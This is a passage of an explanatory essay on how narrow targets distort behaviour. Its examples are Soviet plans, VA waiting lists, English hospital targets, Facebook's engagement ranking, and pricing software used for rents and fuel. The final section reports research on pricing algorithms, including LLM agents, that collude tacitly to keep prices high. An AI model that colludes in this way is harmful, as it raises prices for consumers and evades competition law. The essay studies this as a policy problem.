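Two findings do not fit this explanation well. Gupta and colleagues estimate a larger effect on deaths in cities (2.6 points) than in rural areas (1.4 points), although city patients usually have more homes to choose from. The estimates are imprecise enough that the real difference could be zero. Gandhi and colleagues also cite research in which private equity firms raised prices and lowered quality in supermarkets, where shoppers can judge the goods and go elsewhere. Perhaps debt can push a company to cut quality even when customers will notice. Buyers' ignorance probably makes the harm worse, but harm does not seem to require it.

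If ignorance is part of the problem, better information should help. In December 2008, the federal government began rating each nursing home from one to five stars. Research that Gandhi and colleagues cite found that one-star homes typically lost 8 per cent of their market share and five-star homes gained over 6 per cent. Private equity homes responded more than comparable homes, spending about $45,000 more on staff at a typical home and improving more on health inspections.

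The firms also paid close attention to how the rating worked. It gave extra credit for registered nurses but treated licensed practical nurses the same as nursing assistants, who are cheaper. Compared with other homes, private equity homes increased registered nurses' hours by 17 per cent and cut licensed practical nurses' hours by 5 per cent. This may have been good for patients, but it makes the choice of what the rating measures important. For short-stay patients, the rating includes mobility, pressure ulcers and pain, but not deaths.

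## Targets without profit: Soviet plans and public hospitals

Private equity firms adjusted their nursing homes' staffing to suit the star rating, but organisations without shareholders respond to measures too. Soviet factories and public hospitals can therefore help to separate the damage done by profit from the damage done by narrow targets. Money could still be a motive in these cases, because factory managers and hospital directors could earn bonuses for good figures.

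### Plans in tonnes and roubles

The Soviet government told each factory how much to produce and paid managers a bonus for fulfilling the plan. Planners could not specify every product in every size, so they added up different goods in a common unit such as weight, length or value in roubles. *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry*, by the economist Alec Nove (1958), describes the trouble these totals caused.

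Each unit of measurement distorted production differently. A steel mill with a plan in tonnes had no reason to save steel, and Soviet sheet steel was notoriously heavy and thick. If a buyer needs 1,000 square metres of sheet, a mill that rolls it 3 millimetres thick instead of 2 gets credit for 50 per cent more tonnes. A plan based on length would have rewarded the mill for making the sheet thin or narrow. A plan in roubles favoured expensive materials. Transport managers, whose plans counted tonnes multiplied by kilometres, did best by carrying heavy goods a long way.

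The best-known example is a cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*, in which a factory fulfils its plan by making one gigantic nail, shown hanging from a crane. Nobody seems to have found a real factory that did this. Soviet publications reported plenty of real cases of waste, and everyone knew about the problem, but it persisted.

Gross output, the total value of everything that factories produced, could also rise without factories making any more goods. Suppose a mill sells steel for 60 roubles to a factory that turns it into a machine worth 100. Gross output is 160, because the steel counts twice. If the factory uses 80 roubles' worth of steel in the same machine and raises the price to 120, gross output rises to 200, but the country still has one machine. CIA analysts concluded that double counting and disguised price rises inflated official growth figures, particularly for machinery,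 where a factory could justify a higher price by presenting a machine as a new product. Their own index, based on physical quantities, grew substantially more slowly and suggested that the economy seldom met its overall plan. Soviet output did grow a good deal over the century, so the targets were not useless, but the official figures became a poor guide to how much.

### The ratchet

Planners tended to base next year's target on this year's result, which economists call the ratchet effect. Suppose a factory can make 110 tonnes in a normal year but only 100 when deliveries arrive late. The plan is 100, and the manager gets a bonus for meeting it. If he makes 110, the planners raise the plan to 110, and he loses his bonus the next time deliveries are late. If he makes exactly 100 every year, he always gets the bonus. The country loses 10 tonnes in every normal year, and the planners never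 find out that the factory can make 110.

Planners could promise not to raise the target, but the promise is hard to believe because once they have seen the factory make 110 tonnes, they have good reason to ask for 110. Wells Fargo's quotas also rose with past sales, though staff responded by inventing sales rather than holding back real ones.

### The waiting list in Phoenix

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), runs public hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces. Employees' performance contracts included its goal of giving patients appointments within 14 days. In 2014, after whistleblowers complained about the Phoenix hospital system, the VA Office of Inspector General compared the system's figures with patients' records. It published interim findings in *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and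 Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014) and final findings in *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014).

| Primary care in Phoenix, 2013 | Hospital's figure | Inspectors' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a new patient | 24 days | 115 days |
| New patients seen within 14 days (August) | 50% | 16% |
| All patients seen within 7 days (June to August) | 86% | 59% |

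For existing patients, the wait was supposed to run from the date the veteran wanted. Many clerks instead found the next free slot, asked the veteran whether it would do, and entered that date as the one he had wanted, so the recorded wait was zero. Of 40 primary care clerks and supervisors, 30 told the inspectors that they used the wrong date. For new patients, the recorded wait began only when a clerk made the appointment or put the veteran on the electronic waiting list. Some clerks printed out requests and kept them in their desks for weeks, and one had about 200. The official list had 1,400 veterans on it, and the inspectors found more than 3,500 others who were waiting but not listed.

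The hospital's director, Sharon Helman, had set what she called a "Wildly Important Goal" that every primary care doctor's third-next available appointment be no more than seven days away. (The first two free slots may just be cancellations.) The average for new patients fell from 111 days in February 2013 to about 18 in May, while clerks were holding back requests, and to a low of about 12 in August, when about 1,200 veterans were on the waiting list. Clerks had not booked appointments for these patients, so doctors' diaries had gaps.

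Helman claimed the improvement in her annual self-assessment. She received a 1.5 per cent pay rise and an award of $8,495, both of which VA later took back. Doctors' performance pay also depended partly on the wait for the third-next available appointment. Clerks had less to gain, but some said they changed dates because of pressure to meet the goals. Supervisors told them to "fix" any appointment that showed a wait of more than 14 days.

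The harm to patients is harder to establish than the false figures. Inspectors identified 40 people who had died while on the electronic list. In a wider review of 3,409 patients, they found 28 with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died, but could not conclude that the delays had caused the deaths. At least a quarter of the 226 new patients sampled for the 115-day figure had received other care from the hospital system, for example in the emergency department. The goal did not create the queue, because 2,700 new patients were already waiting the year before. The false figures mattered mainly because they hid the queue from people who could have acted on it.

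The inspectors opened investigations at 93 VHA sites and found manipulated waiting times throughout the system, not only in Phoenix. A senior VHA official had described many of the same tricks in a 2010 memo and ordered hospitals to stop using them. The inspectors had published 18 reports on scheduling and waiting times since 2005, and VHA had disputed some of their findings. In May 2013, VHA waived that year's requirement for hospital directors to certify that they were following the scheduling rules.

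### English hospitals and the Scottish comparison

English hospital managers faced harsher treatment than Helman's staff, and the results were better. The government cut the maximum wait for planned treatment from 18 months in 2000 to six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008, according to the Office of Health Economics' *You Don’t Always Get What You Want*. The government also published each hospital's waiting times. Managers who missed the targets risked losing their jobs, and critics called the policy "targets and terror".

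In *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but no such policy. The Office of Health Economics (2016) reports that the share of English patients waiting more than six months fell by about 6 or 7 percentage points relative to Scotland. A follow-up study found no worsening in deaths or readmissions.

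A hospital can meet a limit on long waits by making other patients wait a bit longer. But *Do Waiting time targets work?*, the researchers' summary for the University of Bristol, reports that shorter waits fell as well. England began with more long waits than Scotland and ended near the Scottish level, so some of the gain may have been catching up that would have happened anyway. With only two countries in the study, it is hard to tell.

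*Incentives and targets in hospital care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) suggests that targets may work where people broadly agree that performance has to improve. Agreement can't be the whole explanation, since presumably hardly anyone at the VHA thought veterans should wait longer.

### Four hours in the emergency department

From 2004, English hospitals also had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered this target to 95 per cent in 2010. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment it received for treating one.

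The target applied to every hospital at once, and nobody had collected systematic data beforehand, so *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) estimated its effect from 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013. Far more patients left just before four hours than just after. The researchers assumed that the target did not affect waits of less than three hours or more than six hours and 40 minutes, and used those waits to estimate a smooth curve showing how the waits in between would have been distributed without the target. By this estimate, the target shortened waits in that range by 21 minutes on average, and by 59 minutes for patients whose waits it brought under four hours.

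Comparing death rates on either side of four hours would be misleading, because patients who wait longer tend to be sicker. Suppose 60 of every 100 patients who leave in the hour before the deadline would have left then anyway, and the other 40 would have left later. If 2 per cent of the first group and 4 per cent of the second would have died without the target, the expected death rate is (60 × 2% + 40 × 4%) / 100 = 2.8%. If only 2.4 per cent die, the target has reduced the rate by 0.4 percentage points, or about 14 per cent.

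Those numbers are invented, but Gruber and colleagues found an equally large reduction in deaths within 30 days. By the end of a year, the reduction had shrunk to about 3 per cent. The method assumes that the patients whom staff hurried were typical of those who would otherwise have waited more than four hours. Their ages fit this assumption, but their records of past illness were slightly worse than expected, which would make the true benefit larger than the estimate.

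Staff did distort treatment to meet the deadline. The chance of admission to a ward rose by 4.6 percentage points. The extra admissions, which Gruber and colleagues call placeholders, brought no clear increase in procedures or time spent in hospital. But they raised government payments to hospitals, and total costs rose by about 5 per cent. If the benefit lasts only a year and brings no later costs, each year of life saved cost about $43,000.

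The pattern of deaths suggests that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, saved the lives. Patients with more severe diagnoses had larger reductions in waiting time and in deaths, without a larger rise in admissions. When wards were crowded, hospitals admitted fewer extra patients, yet deaths fell by about the same amount. A later study of more than 5 million English patients also linked waiting to deaths, with one extra death for every 82 people whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*.

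English staff had less opportunity to falsify the figures than clerks in Phoenix. The clock started when a patient first spoke to the receptionist, while a clerk in Phoenix could delay starting it for weeks. Gruber and colleagues looked for suspicious patterns in the final digits of the recorded waits and concluded that staff had probably miscoded less than 1 per cent of them. The English measure was also closer to its purpose. A shorter emergency wait benefits a seriously ill patient even if the hospital arranges it only to avoid a fine, whereas an open appointment doesn't help a veteran whose request has been left in a drawer.

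### What profit adds

A narrow target can do harm without profit, as it did in the Soviet factories and the Phoenix hospital. How much profit adds to that harm is a matter of judgement, because none of these researchers could change an organisation's owners while keeping its target the same.

Profit often brings larger rewards. Helman's award was 5 per cent of her salary, while a private equity firm's managers would typically keep 2 million of a 10 million gain. But the English managers had a great deal to lose, and the threat seems to have helped patients. Strong incentives can help when the measure is good, although they increase the harm from a bad one.

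Competition can spread a harmful practice. A plant that saves 4 million by skipping its filter can use the money to undercut cleaner rivals or buy them. Phoenix's false figures won its director an award, but did not enable her hospital to take over others. Similar tricks were common across VHA even without a market to spread them, probably because every hospital faced the same goals and used the same scheduling system.

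Companies can also spend their profits to keep the rules weak, as Ethyl did when it helped pay for most of the research on lead. A public body has less money for this but may not need it. VHA could waive its own checks, and the Soviet state set the targets, owned the factories and published the results.

On the other hand, a company can lose customers and go bankrupt. In a competitive market, a mill that sold needlessly thick steel would lose orders to one that did not, and a factory that hid a tenth of its capacity would lose sales. Soviet buyers, however, had little choice of supplier. In Phoenix, the figures improved when a veteran gave up and went elsewhere, because the queue got shorter, whereas a private clinic would have lost income.

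The threat of losing customers does little to protect a nursing home patient with dementia, and nothing to protect people downwind of a factory. Public ownership doesn't necessarily protect them either. A production plan set in tonnes leaves out smoke just as a company's accounts do, and some state-owned refineries put lead in petrol. Profit probably makes a narrow target less dangerous for buyers who can judge what they are getting, but more dangerous for everyone else, because a company that harms outsiders can use the profits to grow.

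## Facebook's feed: machine learning aimed at engagement

Facebook's paying customers are advertisers, who can spend their money elsewhere if their adverts don't work. Its users pay nothing, so the company can't tell from its sales whether they are satisfied. Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021), which drew on leaked company documents, reported that selling users' attention to advertisers brought in nearly all of the company's $86 billion revenue in 2020. The company renamed itself Meta in 2021 and also owns Instagram. Its revenue reached $201 billion in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* (2026).

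### How the feed chooses posts

Nobody could read everything on a social network. On Twitter (now X), for example, people write about 400 million posts a day and each user reads a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The network's software removes clearly illegal posts, gathers candidate posts for each user, ranks them and inserts adverts.

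Keeping people entertained is too vague a goal for ranking one post above another, so companies aim at engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent. Engineers train a machine learning model on records of what users did with earlier posts. For each new post, the model estimates the chance that a particular user will like it, comment on it or share it. Twitter's system predicted ten such actions in April 2023, including whether the user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) explain in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. The software multiplies each chance by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top:

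score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

Users who find plenty to react to tend to stay longer or come back sooner, so they see more adverts. The score is therefore a proxy for advertising revenue.

### The 2018 weights

In 2017 Facebook's users were liking, commenting and resharing less, and staff feared that people might eventually leave. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the feed would favour interaction with friends and family over video and news. He said that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being, and that he expected the change to reduce the time they spent on Facebook. In a training video, an employee explained the change by saying that the company had an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

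The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the points that staff settled on for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare (roughly five different words or more) | 30 |

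Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook gave an RSVP 30 points. The company could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

Staff chose these weights in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries and ran experiments to predict how many more posts people would write if they got extra likes or comments. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the kind of interaction. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with no added text earned five times as many points as a like.

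Suppose a user has a 30 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1 per cent chance of writing a proper comment on it. Another friend has reshared a political argument, which the user has a 5 per cent chance of liking and a 4 per cent chance of commenting on. If the ranking uses these points directly and gives friends' posts full weight, the photo scores 0.30 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.60 and the argument scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.04 × 30 = 1.25. The argument ranks higher, although the user is six times as likely to like the photo. If the argument had come directly from a stranger, it would have scored 0.375 and ranked lower.

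### Angrier posts

The change worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but according to an internal note cited by Metz, the change increased revenue and time spent in the feed. Both could be right, since the feed is only part of the site.

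But when Facebook surveyed users that summer, many said that their feeds had got worse. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained that divisive posts were doing best. One about things that white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while articles on self-care and animals did poorly. BuzzFeed's traffic had just fallen by 13 per cent, so Peretti had an interest in complaining. A Facebook researcher investigated and found that links with more negative comments got more clicks, both at BuzzFeed and at other popular publishers. This correlation doesn't show that negative comments led to more clicks, because an upsetting story may attract both.

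Political parties also adapted. In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had gone from half negative posts to 80 per cent negative, and that the team blamed the new ranking. Parties in Spain said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Similar complaints from Taiwan and India support these accounts, although the politicians may have wanted somebody else to blame for their attacks. If the parties were right, this was the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. The parties provoked real comments, unlike Wells Fargo's staff, who had faked sales, but the ranking gave a furious row as many points as a friendly conversation.

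### The fixes

Facebook's data scientists traced part of the problem to "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Early tests suggested that reducing this boost for civic and health information would reduce false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending it to other subjects. She told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn’t launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on likely comments and shares for political posts.

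The company also cut the weight of the "angry" emoji from 5 points to 1.5, and later to zero. Staff had discussed with the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* made this emoji famous. But the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that the other reaction emojis had the same weight and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". The 30 points for a comment probably mattered much more than the points for an "angry" reaction.

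Facebook acted faster when MSI reduced usage. In April 2018 it found that the measure was reducing daily users on Android phones in India, and by the end of September it had switched 11 countries to a different mix with more video. Its staff were warning about divisive content by November 2018, but the broader change for political posts was still in testing almost three years later. The delay may be partly because a fall in daily users is much easier to measure than a nastier political debate. Still, Stepanov's account suggests that engagement took priority when it conflicted with reducing divisive content.

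Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, replied that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to deal with this. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a good answer to the claim that Facebook created them, but it does not address the narrower complaint from the company's own researchers, one of whom wrote that the financial incentives its algorithms created did not seem "aligned with our mission".

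That researcher described a target-purpose gap, at least if Facebook's purpose was the one Zuckerberg had announced. By early 2019 the ranking team had also concluded that pursuing MSI no longer increased visits, so the measure had stopped helping the business too. The profit-welfare gap is harder to establish, because the leaked documents consist largely of surveys, correlations and complaints.

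### Switching the ranking off

Around the 2020 US presidential election, outside academics and Meta's researchers ran experiments on volunteers. Meta paid the costs, as *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* acknowledges, but it could not censor the findings, and the lead academics had the final say over the papers' content. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) summarises the results.

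In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some volunteers a chronological, newest-first feed and left others with the usual ranking. The experiment covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Volunteers with the ranked feed spent 73 per cent more time on Facebook than the average American user. Those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more, so the switch cut their use by about a fifth.

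On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 43 per cent less uncivil content but 69 per cent more content from untrustworthy sources, which initially made up 2.6 per cent of the average feed. After three months, the researchers found no significant change in political polarisation.

A second experiment removed reshared posts, a more drastic version of a change some of Facebook's data scientists had proposed. Content from untrustworthy sources fell by 31 per cent. Political news fell by more than half, and people knew less about the news as a result. Polarisation did not change measurably either.

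These results are good evidence against the idea that a few months of ranking makes an individual user more extreme. They are weaker evidence about the effect of ranking as a whole, because politicians and publishers kept writing for everyone else's feed. If ranking led Polish parties to attack each other, a Polish voter with a chronological feed would still see the attacks. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* adds that a chronological feed is a poor comparison, since people follow far more pages and groups than they could stand to see unfiltered.

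Switching off a ranked feed may also fail to undo its effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this on X in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They paid nearly 5,000 American users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations, while the views of those who switched the other way did not change. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching to the chronological feed. Neither switch affected polarisation. X has a different owner and formula, so Facebook's ranking may not have had the same political effect.

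### What users say they want

A ranking can serve users badly without changing their politics. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, plus the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Each user then rated their own tweets in random order.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Overall, users wanted to see the ranked tweets very slightly more than the recent ones, but they wanted to see the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had nevertheless found that ranking made people spend more time on the site.

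Milli and colleagues also re-sorted the same tweets by what each user said they wanted to see. Anger and hostility fell, but mostly because tweets from the other political side dropped out. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 Americans in the autumn of 2024 for *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. On a scale from −1 to 1, people's stated values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values that the ranking promoted. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans. One reason for it may be that people reply to things they dislike. According to the paper, X's formula has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The data on what people replied to came from few users, and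 nobody has yet tested the explanation in an experiment.

### Paying people to leave

Companies can reply that people who disliked a feed would stop using it. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited about 2,700 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections. The typical user wanted around $100 to deactivate their account for four weeks. The researchers then paid a randomly chosen group to do so.

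People who left Facebook in a 2018 experiment gained about an hour a day, which they spent partly with friends and family and partly watching television alone. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, a small improvement, and they knew less about the news. Their views on political issues became less polarised, though a larger experiment that Allcott led before the 2020 election found effects on polarisation close to zero. Several weeks after the 2018 experiment ended, the people who had left were still using Facebook's mobile app about a fifth less than those who had not.

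Habit may partly explain why someone would demand $100 to give something up and then feel slightly better without it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) found another reason in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, which covers TikTok and Instagram. They asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave each platform for four weeks while other students stayed. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. They also asked what the students would pay, or need to receive, if everyone taking part at their university left together. On average, students would have *paid* $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave TikTok, and $10 for Instagram.

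Taking a campus without TikTok as zero, these averages imply the following values for a student over the four weeks:

| | Value to the student |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses TikTok | $0 |
| Everyone uses TikTok | −$28 |
| Everyone except this student uses TikTok | −$87 |

On these figures, TikTok's existence leaves the average student $28 worse off. A student who left alone would be $87 worse off, and so asks for $59 to leave. The usual way of valuing a free product would mistake that $59 for the benefit of having TikTok, but most of it is a loss that TikTok's popularity created. Each user adds to the harm to anyone who stays off, an externality that nobody can escape by leaving alone.

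Some students like TikTok and would be sorry to see it go, though the averages don't show this. Students may also find it hard to imagine a campus without it, and their views may not match those of older users. Fashionable clothes can create much the same trap without machine learning. But because of the trap, heavy use does not prove that a company's users are better off.

### Adolescents and the courts

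The fiercest dispute is about Instagram's effect on teenagers. In 2019 Instagram's researchers told colleagues that the app made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. After the Wall Street Journal published this in 2021, the company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that for most other problems, more of the affected teenagers said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. Both sides relied on what teenagers thought the app did to them, which is weak evidence of its effects.

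Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being. A few could still be seriously harmed even if the average effect is small. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times from 2004 to 2006, and found that students' mental health got worse after it arrived. Facebook had no news feed for most of that period, so engagement ranking can't have been the cause.

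In 2026, a Los Angeles jury considered the case of Kaley, a 20-year-old Californian who began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. She said the apps had addicted her and contributed to her depression. Under Section 230 of a 1996 law, American internet companies are generally not liable for what their users post, so her lawyers attacked the design of the apps, including endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. Jurors had to ignore the content of the posts and videos.

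Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* describes the companies' defence. Meta blamed Kaley's turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that it was more like television than social media, and that she had averaged one minute a day on its endless feed of short videos. But her lawyers had to show only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm.

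On 25 March the jury found Meta and YouTube liable and awarded the plaintiff $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. Meta's share was 70 per cent. The jurors were not unanimous, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. On 24 March, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking state child exploitation laws, in a case that was more about predators than addiction.

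In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused the companies a new trial in Los Angeles. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had caused harm regardless of the content (Legal Reader, *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case*). Meta appealed in July, and YouTube appealed a few days later (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

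The verdict concerns one person and does not show how much harm the apps do on average. Meta's $4.2 million share is a tiny charge for damage, equal to about 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue. The other cases matter more. Legal Reader counts more than 3,300 in California's state courts and another 2,400 in federal court. If all 5,700 ended with a $6 million award, the total would be about $34 billion. Not all of them will, but companies that expect to pay even a modest share of that total have a much stronger reason to change their designs.

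### What machine learning added

Newspapers and television stations sold audiences to advertisers long before Facebook did, and their editors knew that scandal attracts attention. But a newspaper editor had to choose one front page for everybody, while Facebook's software selects posts for each user separately, so the software can show a political argument to the people most likely to join in and leave it out of everyone else's feed.

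The software also makes it easy to test changes constantly. A company can try a new formula on a random group of users and soon see whether they return more often. An editor could learn from sales figures too, but much more slowly and with many other things changing at once. Constant testing increases optimisation pressure on whatever the tests measure. Facebook's tests in 2018 measured comments and daily users, and a party in Poland could fill its page with attacks without lowering either figure.

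Facebook's ranking had some effects that nobody had specifically chosen, whereas an editor who prints a scandal has decided to print it. Facebook staff decided that a comment was worth 30 points, the model learned which posts attract comments, and political parties worked out what the ranking favoured. James Barnes, a former employee, said the platform had grown so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire. That is a reasonable excuse for the first few months, but once researchers had reported the effects, keeping the weights was a deliberate decision.

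The chronological feed experiment comes closest to comparing the same company with and without ranking. Compared with the chronological feed, ranking raised use by about a quarter. On Facebook, it also increased uncivil content by about 75 per cent and reduced content from untrustworthy sources by about 40 per cent, at least in the short run. Endless scrolling, which Kaley's lawyers blamed for much of her harm, also works with a chronological feed and needs no machine learning.

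## Pricing software in rents, fuel and simulated markets

Landlords, petrol stations, airlines and online shops use software to decide what to charge. This software can weaken competition, which is one of the conditions under which profit serves the public. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) cites research finding that the share of pricing jobs involving AI grew more than tenfold after 2010.

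### Why cartels fall apart

Rivals who want to raise prices together have to agree on a price, notice when somebody undercuts it, and punish whoever did. This is hard for people because they have to meet or write to one another, which leaves evidence, and because each can gain by cheating.

The size of the temptation is easy to work out in a simulated market that Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, share with several other research teams. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. In each round, a seller's sales are

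100 × e^((2 − own price)/0.25) / [e^((2 − own price)/0.25) + e^((2 − rival's price)/0.25) + 1],

where the final 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. A cheaper seller gets more of the customers but not all of them. The formula gives these profits per round:

| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 1.473 | 1.473 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
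| A undercuts B | 1.66 | 1.925 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

At the competitive price, neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. At the monopoly price, seller A can gain 7.4 a round by undercutting seller B. But once B notices and both return to the competitive price, A earns 11.5 less in every later round than if both had kept the monopoly price. Suppose A values each round's profit at 95 per cent of the same profit one round earlier. Undercutting is then profitable only if B takes at least 19 rounds to react. A manager who checks a rival's prices now and then could easily miss that many rounds, whereas software that checks constantly would react in the next one.

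Software can also carry out an agreement between people. In 2015 David Topkins pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing the prices of posters on Amazon. He and other sellers had agreed to use software to coordinate their prices. Ordinary cartel law covered that case. The law is harder to apply when rivals give private data to one company that advises them all, and harder still when each rival runs its own algorithm that learns from the market and never contacts the others. Such independent algorithms may collude tacitly, keeping prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement.

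### RealPage's rent recommendations

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to large American landlords. The landlords gave it private information, including the rents that tenants had actually agreed to pay. The software combined this with data from competing buildings and recommended prices for each landlord's flats every day. The data on competitors included the rents they actually received, as well as the asking rents that anyone can look up. Landlords could reject a recommendation, but they could also set the software to accept them automatically.

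ProPublica drew public attention to the software in October 2022, and in August 2024 the Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage. They claimed that landlords had unlawfully shared sensitive data through the company and used its recommendations to align their rents. They also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for this kind of software, of which it had about 80 per cent. The complaint quoted a RealPage executive who saw a "greater good in everybody succeeding" instead of competing. RealPage replied that landlords were free to ignore its recommendations and that the software sometimes recommended lower rents.

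In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, the economists Calder-Wang and Kim found some support for both sides. Buildings that used pricing software raised rents more than other buildings when demand was strong and cut them more when it was weak. Those cuts are a benefit because they fill flats that would otherwise stand empty. But rents were also higher where more landlords used the software, and the economists estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of some 4 million flats, or roughly $1.2 billion a year. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated the cost at about $70 a month for each affected flat, or $3.8 billion in total for 2023.

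Both estimates depend on a model of how tenants choose between buildings, because nobody can observe what rents the same landlords would have charged without the software. The gap between $25 and $70 fairly indicates how uncertain the harm is.

In November 2025 the Department of Justice proposed a settlement under which RealPage would pay no fine and admit no wrongdoing. The company would use other landlords' private data only when it was at least 12 months old, remove features that held back rent cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor. The age limit would make it harder for landlords to detect a rival undercutting them, since year-old leases don't show recent rent cuts.

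States have gone further. In October 2025, New York banned landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates between them by collecting and analysing several landlords' data. The same month, California passed a law against using shared pricing algorithms as part of a conspiracy or coercing others to adopt the algorithms' recommendations. The law also made it easier to bring a case without direct evidence of an agreement.

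### German petrol stations

Petrol stations in Germany have to report every price change to the national competition authority, which passes the data to apps for drivers. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2024) used these records to study pricing software that became widely available there in 2017. No public list shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifted at about the same time.

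Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, for instance because they expect demand to grow. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by other stations of the same brand. A brand's head office influences whether its stations adopt, but its decision should have little to do with conditions on any one street.

They found that adoption raised margins, the difference between the pump price and the wholesale cost, but only at stations with local competitors. A 2020 version of the study put the average increase at 9 per cent for these stations. Where there were exactly two stations, margins stayed the same if one adopted and rose by 28 per cent if both did. In the published version, too, margins were higher only where every local competitor had adopted. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28 per cent increase would add just over 2 cents to the price.

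The comparison with local monopolists makes this study persuasive. They had no competition for the software to soften, but they should still have benefited if it raised profits simply by predicting demand. In the 2020 version, margins also began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would fit algorithms gradually learning not to undercut each other.

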